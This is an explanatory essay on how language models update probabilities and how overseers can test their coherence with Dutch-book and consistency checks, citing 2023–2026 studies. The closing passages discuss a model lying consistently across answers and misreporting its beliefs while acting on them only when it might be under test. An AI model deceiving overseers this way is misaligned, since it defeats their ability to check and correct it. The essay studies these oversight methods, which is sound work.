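| Correct weight of three agreeing reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
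| Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are close to today's best models, were almost exactly right. At a dependence of 0.3, they gave three agreeing reports weights of 1.700 and 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreement too much weight at every level of dependence. Starting from even odds, three copies of one report should leave it 65% sure, but a weight of 2.91 would make it 86% sure. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the prior.

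Of the four models, only Opus and Sol could reason before answering, so the pattern fits what Filbry and colleagues found. But Opus and Sol are also stronger models, and the experiment does not show whether the pattern is due to their reasoning or their greater overall ability.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, but their typical error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Luna mostly failed to follow it but improved slightly anyway. How well a model follows a rule against double counting is therefore a bad measure of whether the rule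 helps.

The test specified exactly how dependent the reports were, so it shows that the best models can do the calculation, but not that they would detect when five news articles rely on the same press release without being told.

### Taking hedged answers out of the model's hands

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for medical interviews, in which patients often say things like "I think I had a fever." The language model converts each reply into a finding, such as fever, and one of five labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A separate program does all the probability calculations. It turns the label into a confidence between 0 and 1, updates the probabilities of the diseases, and picks the next question. It makes a diagnosis only when one disease's probability passes a set threshold.

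The update is a form of virtual evidence. The program weights the usual likelihoods by the confidence and gives the remaining weight to a neutral value that favours no disease. Suppose 80% of people with one disease have a fever, against 20% of people with another. A definite fever multiplies the odds of the first disease over the second by 4. With a confidence of 0.5 and a neutral value of 0.5, the likelihoods become 0.65 and 0.35, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. As with other virtual evidence, the order of the patient's answers does not affect the result.

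In tests with simulated patients, Kesmen and colleagues found that cheap language models with this program beat much larger models conducting the interview alone. The advantage remained when all the program's medical knowledge came from the model it was being compared with. This suggests that the model contained useful knowledge that it did not apply well in conversation.

The medical program's success seems to conflict with two other results. Chen and colleagues found that exact calculation from a model's own probabilities often did worse than the model's heuristics. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt an older system that did the calculation for 20 Questions outside the model, and found that newer reasoning models did equally well without it. But the medical program also chooses the questions and decides when to stop, so its success is not all due to better updating. Another reason to calculate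 outside the model is that people can inspect the calculation. A doctor can see which answer changed the diagnosis and by how much.

The program makes two assumptions that can fail. It treats a patient's answers as independent once the disease is fixed, so it may double-count "I had a fever" and "I was sweating at night." It also assumes that whether a patient hedges depends only on the finding. If one disease causes confusion, an uncertain answer is itself a symptom, and the likelihoods should reflect that.

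### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Fine-tuning a model to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program can teach it to update better without writing out its reasoning. In the standard task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. After each round it learns which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

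Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training a model on the Bayesian program's guesses about which flights users would choose, rather than on the flights they actually chose. Many of these guesses are wrong, especially in early rounds, but training on them was meant to teach the model to stay uncertain. Nobody can predict the user's choice in the first round, so training on the true answer mostly teaches the model to be confident without enough evidence.

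*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared training Gemma 2 9B on the Bayesian program's guesses with training it on true answers. The model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the one trained on true answers 69%. The original model was close to the 33% expected by chance. Higher agreement is expected from a model trained to imitate the program, but the errors differed too. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it assigned an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Reordering the early rounds did not significantly affect either model.

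Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to examine the models' internal states. The Bayesian program's beliefs about the user were easier to recover from the model trained on its guesses than from the other model. Copying the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs into the other model improved its recommendations, but they remained worse than the Bayesian-trained model's. The Bayesian-trained model also used its beliefs well, while the other model's recommendations did not reflect some of the information in its beliefs. Training on the program's guesses therefore appears to improve both a model's beliefs and its use of them.

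However, the evidence in this task is a definite choice. In the noisy tests, the experimenters replaced some choices with random ones but gave the models no sign that these were less reliable. Nobody knows whether the training would help with a user who chose hesitantly, for example by saying, "The second flight, I suppose."

### How could one test for rigidity?

None of these experiments tests rigidity, and no published study of language models seems to have tested it directly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses the law of iterated expectation, a general form of the law of total probability, to test whether credences are consistent with each other at one time. Rigidity instead requires conditional credences to stay the same when an uncertain report arrives.

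A test needs only a partition into E and not-E, for which *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) sets out Jeffrey's rule and the rigidity assumption. Let E be the proposition that dockers are on strike, and H that a shipment will be late. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Elicit the model's credence in H given E, and in H given not-E.
2. Show it an ambiguous report, such as a message from the port with half the letters missing.
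3. Elicit its new credence in E and its new credence in H.
4. Subtract the credence in H that Jeffrey's rule gives from the one the model stated.

gap = P_new(H) − [P_old(H|E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H|not-E) × P_new(not-E)]

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.9 for a late shipment given a strike and 0.3 given no strike. After the garbled message, it assigns probability 0.6 to a strike and 0.75 to a late shipment. Jeffrey's rule gives a late shipment a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66, which is 0.09 lower than the model's figure.

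A gap can arise because the model's conditional credences have changed, which is a failure of rigidity, or because its new credences are inconsistent with each other, which is ordinary incoherence. Eliciting the conditional credences again after the report shows how much each contributes. If they are now 0.95 and 0.3, the new credence in H should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.69. The change in the conditional credences then explains 0.03 of the gap, and incoherence explains the other 0.06.

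The test also needs controls. Given the Oxford results, a model that can see its earlier answers might just do the arithmetic, while a model answering in unrelated conversations might show a large gap even without a report. A good compromise is to ask each question in a separate branch of the same conversation, as Luo and colleagues did, and to repeat each question many times to average out the randomness. The experimenters should also measure the gap after an irrelevant message, as Li and colleagues did with their unrelated passage, and subtract it.

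Even a reliable gap from changed conditional credences would not show that the model is irrational. If the garbled message also seems to mention a storm, the model should assign a higher probability to a late shipment whether or not there is a strike. One way to exclude such extra evidence is to start with a message that is only about the strike, delete letters at random, and tell the model how the message was made. A second set of messages should deliberately include a hint about the weather. A good reasoner would show no gap with the first set and a positive gap with the second. A model with no gap in either would be applying Jeffrey's rule even when its conditional credences should change.

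A gap of zero would not prove that rigidity held either, because changes in the conditional credences can cancel out. If they moved from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.3 to 0.45, the new credence in H would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.66, exactly what Jeffrey's rule gives. Testing several propositions H for each report would reduce the chance of missing such coincidences.

The gap is also calculated from the model's new credence in a strike, whether or not the evidence justified that credence. A model might raise it to 0.6 because of a message it should have ignored, or treat ten copies of the message as ten independent reports, and still show no gap. Two models that both arrive at 0.6 might also differ in how easily the next report would change that credence, and the experimenters would have to send another message to find out.

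## What can an overseer learn from a model's incoherence?

The test for rigidity, like every test of coherence, compares a model's answers with each other instead of with the facts, so whoever runs it doesn't have to find out whether the shipment was late. This suits an *overseer*, a person or system that tests or trains a model, often without knowing the right answers.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made an early case for consistency tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the overseer can't tell which.

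Chess is a harder case, because few people can say whether a superhuman engine has judged a position correctly. But if the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues used this fact to test Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, on 200,000 positions. In 0.6% of them, two versions of the same position got scores more than 0.25 apart. For the strongest version of the engine they attacked, a program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so an overseer who samples at random will miss many failures.

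### From forecasts to a guaranteed profit

Hand-picked checks can miss inconsistencies that involve several answers at once. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the whole Dutch book theorem as the test instead. Because the converse theorem also holds, a model that passes this test cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. But conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question count as a violation.

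Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, carried out the test on forecasts of stock returns:

1. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.
2. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above.
3. They listed the 14 events that one can build from these ranges, such as "between −1 and 1", leaving out the impossible event and the certain one.
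4. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers.
5. They treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit that a bookie could guarantee.

The last step is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bookie chooses a stake b_i for each event, with a negative stake for selling, to make this as large as possible:

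the minimum, over all outcomes j, of the sum over events i of b_i × (M_ij − p_i)

The sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1, since otherwise the bookie could multiply any profit without limit.

In one especially incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bookie buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so he keeps about 0.011.

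The profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the other by the same amount would make them add up, and no set of smaller changes would.

### What made the forecasts incoherent

Andrews and Sarkar did most of their tests on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.0021 per unit staked. This is small, but rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of it. That average was the lowest among 15 models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest was 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2.

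Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall below −1, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can never lower the largest guaranteed profit, because the bookie can ignore them. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. In the "dispersed" sets, they did not have to. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets.

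Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit tenfold. The experimenters added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the forecasts less coherent. In one of the two worst, the requester claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. This probably hurt coherence because the model was given the same 70% with both a question and its negation. If it moved both answers towards 70%, they would add up to more than 100%. The effect of the coffee note is harder to explain.

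GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers on all five attempts 95% of the time, so randomness was not the main cause. When the experimenters put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. Filbry and colleagues had found the same contrast between separate conversations and a single one. They recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their probabilities, which would help keep beliefs consistent across conversations and let people inspect the current ones.

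Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. An overseer would have to wait until 2035 to check the accuracy of the ten-year forecasts.

### Does incoherence predict mistakes?

An overseer usually cares more about whether a model is right than whether it is coherent. Across the 15 models, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across the models, while their error scores varied by only about a tenth.

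In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) compared models' results on ten consistency checks with their forecasting errors, which were measured later. They found that the link between inconsistency and error depends on the type of check. On questions from prediction markets, inconsistency between conditional and unconditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. Inconsistency between the probabilities of a claim and its negation had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions based on news articles. The models dated from 2024, and part of the correlation arises because better models do better on both measures.

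Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader betting against it would choose. The new forecasts did better on the check the program had used, but they were not reliably better on other checks or reliably more accurate. Incoherence is therefore more useful for detecting a problem in a forecaster than for fixing it. The team also notes that a forecaster that always answered 50% would pass several of the checks.

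Consistency can also help an overseer decide which of a model's answers to trust. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence before a question and measured how much the model's answers changed. For example, they put a sentence about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that stayed the same were more often correct. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one is more stable about 92% of the time on arithmetic problems, but only 60% of the time on school statistics questions. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

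An overseer who compares two models must also allow for how confident they are and how the experimenter obtains their probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, "is the label X?" and "is the label not X?". When they calculated the probabilities from the model's first output token, the sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.29 on average. When they asked the model to state its probabilities, the average gap was 0.12. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, had a gap of 0.06, still about five times what its random variation would produce. The researchers also warn that a system that always answers near 0 or 1 can look more coherent than it is, because its answers leave little room for a small inconsistency. They therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both systems gave similar probabilities,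 and Jev still did better.

### How many claims can an overseer check?

The linear program needs a list of every way things could turn out. With the four ranges, one day has four possible outcomes, four days have 256, and 20 days have about a trillion. Checking a large set of logically connected claims for full coherence is *NP-complete*, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

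*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) deals with this by limiting each trader to at most k related claims. With k = 2, a trader can compare a claim with its negation or with a rewording of it. With k = 3, it can also use simple inferences from two premises. For any fixed k, an overseer can check every permitted group of claims in a reasonable time. Garrabrant and colleagues limited their traders' computing time instead of the number of claims.

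Suppose a model gives these probabilities for three mountains of different heights:

- Mountain X is higher than Y: 0.9
- Mountain Y is higher than Z: 0.9
- Mountain X is higher than Z: 0.5

Any two of these probabilities are compatible, so a trader limited to two claims can't guarantee a profit. But if the first two claims are true, the third must be, so its probability should be at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A trader with k = 3 can sell the model tickets on the first two claims for 1.80 and buy one on the third for 0.50, which leaves it with 1.30. Its net payout on the three tickets is at most 1, so it makes at least 0.30.

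Dragonevskiy defines a model as understanding a set of words to a certain degree if no trader with a given k can guarantee more than a given profit from its credences about claims that use them. One can accept the test without accepting the definition. Many philosophers would find the definition too weak because it requires no connection between the words and the world.

### One claim in two styles

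Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can learn its training text perfectly and still have two prices for one claim. Imagine that half of the text comes from an author who asserts the claim and half from an author who denies it. The one who asserts it writes formally 70% of the time and casually 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal passage comes from the author who asserts the claim is:

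(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

A model that predicts this text as well as possible will therefore give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in a casual one. A trader can sell the model a ticket on the claim for 0.70 in a formal conversation and buy one back for 0.30 in a casual one. The two tickets cancel, so the trader keeps 0.40 whether or not the claim is true, or 0.20 per unit of total stake, since there are two tickets.

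Testing the model in only one style would not reveal the problem, because it gives the claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3 in every formal conversation. Training a larger model or using more training text would not remove the problem, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the right probabilities for predicting this text.

The model has arguably made no mistake, because style in the training text is evidence about who is writing, and a model that ignored it would predict less well. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but answers that people who question a deployed model choose their style freely, so it is no longer evidence about whether the claim is true. On this view, the model has not reasoned badly. Its training rewarded it for imitating different authors, but its users need one answer. The requirement to have one price applies only to wordings that the deployer has declared equivalent.

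This answer works well when the overseer chooses the wordings, but less well when ordinary users do, because their style can carry relevant information. If a question about the legal drinking age uses American spelling, it is probably about American law. A deployer who declared the American and British spellings equivalent would penalise the model for a sensible inference.

The theorem also covers only a model trained to predict text. Developers train assistants further in other ways, so we have to measure whether the problem survives that training. Dragonevskiy asked three Qwen 2.5 assistants the same questions in Russian and English. The average profit from the difference was 0.15 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.02 for the 3-billion model and 0.06 for the 7-billion model. The largest was consistent about capital cities but not about which mountain was higher or which river was longer.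 These are small, old models, and the result fits the theorem but doesn't test it, because assistants' answers may differ across languages for other reasons.

An inconsistency can also come from the overseer's tools. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one of the Cyrillic letters labelling the options was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", so the software read some answers backwards. The mismatch between results from different formats revealed the mistake.

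### Training against a trader

If a trader can find a model's inconsistencies, the trader's profit can serve as a training penalty. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer factual questions and penalised it by the amount the best trader with k = 2 could earn. Over four runs, the typical profit from comparing a claim with its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

But two of the four runs ended with the model doing no better than chance on simple chains of inference. Dragonevskiy found that this happened in two ways, both of which left the trader unable to earn anything. Some models gave every claim a probability of about 0.5. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

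A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. The table gives averages over ten runs for each trained model.

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Also trained against the trader and for accurate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from different formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
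| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of inference | 73% | 94% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. A later experiment dropped the trader to separate the effects of the two penalties. The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118, but it did not reduce the profit from different formats. So the trader caused the improvement across formats. Known answers seem to have kept the model from becoming coherent but useless, so an overseer without any could not have used this method safely.

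Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to play the trader. Each time, it could bet on four real inconsistencies and four fake ones, in which the two claims had no logical connection. Nobody told it which were real, but it learned to place about 75% of its money on the real ones. This matters for oversight because ordinary text doesn't list which claims are logically related.

A good coherence score can be misleading. Within a single format, the typical profit against the original Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was almost zero, but Dragonevskiy later found that the model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly everything. A model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation is coherent whichever of them is true, so the low profit was partly a result of excessive confidence. An overseer should therefore check how confident a model's answers are before treating a low profit as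 a good sign.

Training a model on a coherence test also makes the test less useful, because the model may learn to pass without forecasting any better. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a second model could keep generating new checks that it predicts the first will fail.

### What may the overseer know?

An overseer of a language model can easily have all four of a bookie's unfair advantages, from knowing the outcomes to remembering what the agent has forgotten. Under the equal-knowledge standard, a bookie may use only what the agent also knows. None of the studies of language models applies this standard to overseers, so the comparison below is an inference from the cases of Betty, Fred and the forgetful diner.

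| What the overseer knows | Does it meet the standard? | What a sure profit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one conversation | Yes | The model's credences conflict |
| Answers from separate conversations | Only if the model is judged as a whole, on the same evidence | Its prices depend on something other than evidence |
| Its reply to every possible piece of evidence | Only if the model knows these replies too | It will not update as its present credences imply |
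| The outcomes | No | Nothing about coherence |

If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation in the same conversation, it has both figures in its context. The overseer can profit by betting against the model with no other information, so the loss is evidence of a flaw in the model. Checking for incoherence within one conversation is the fairest test, but strong models now pass simple versions of it, so it finds few failures.

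**Separate conversations.** The overseer can see the prices from both conversations, while the model can see only the one it is giving. A strict reading of the standard rules out this advantage, and the model has done nothing incoherent within either conversation. But the overseer uses the other price only to find a profitable trade, and learns nothing from it about stocks or mountains. If both conversations contain the same evidence, a deployer responsible for both can fairly treat the loss as a fault in the whole system.

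The comparison is unfair if one conversation included a document that the other did not. The overseer would then have information that the model lacked in one of them, like someone who remembers the meatballs that the diner has forgotten. The two-style case is less clear. A model might reasonably treat style as evidence until it has been told that the overseer chose the wording at random. The overseer can tell it this and ask again. If the gap between its answers remains, the style is affecting them without being evidence.

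An overseer can save a conversation, continue it once with each report that might arrive, and record what the model says. This shows how the model would revise its beliefs after each report, which the model itself may be unable to predict. Suppose it gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 if an experiment succeeds, but moves to 0.9 when told of a success. An overseer who foresees this jump can offer the model bets that guarantee the overseer a profit. If only the overseer can foresee the jump, that profit does not prove that the model's credences conflict.

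An overseer can easily remove this advantage when the agent is a language model. The overseer shows the model its recorded replies to both success and failure, without revealing which occurred, and asks whether it would change either figure. If the model keeps both 0.7 and 0.9, it has the same information as the overseer, and the loss counts against it. Even before that step, the result is useful to a deployer because every copy of the model may make the same unexpected jump.

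An overseer who knows which stocks rose is like a bookie who can see Betty's coin, so a profit from betting against the model is no evidence of incoherence. But outcomes are the best evidence of accuracy, so an overseer who has them should use them to score the forecasts and keep Dutch books for questions that nobody can check yet.

### Coherent falsehoods and idle beliefs

A model can pass every test of coherence and still be wrong about the world. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and Dragonevskiy mentions a coherent believer in a flat earth. A bettor who relies on logic alone has no guaranteed way to take money from either.

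Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency tests might help catch a lying model, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This may work against a model that has to invent each answer separately, but it is less promising when the model can see its earlier answers and adjust each new lie to fit them.

A model's stated beliefs may also be a poor guide to what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests this on GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical tasks. The experimenters asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

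If the stated probability sums up everything the model uses, its decisions should carry no further information about who is ill. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that it diagnoses 40 of these patients with the illness, and that 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. Its decisions then distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability, so they must depend on information that the probability leaves out.

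In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision added some information to its stated probability. On average, using both instead of the stated probability alone reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. For the stronger models, stated probabilities were therefore incomplete but useful summaries of what guided their decisions.

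The experimenters also tested whether the models' decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and Llama clearly failed the test on one task. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily have coherent probabilities, so an overseer cannot use one kind of test in place of the other.

An overseer who doesn't know which patients were ill can check whether a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities, but not whether the decisions contain information about the patients that those probabilities leave out. Even a model that passed both tests could be deceiving the overseer, by misreporting its beliefs and then acting as if the report were true whenever it might be under test.
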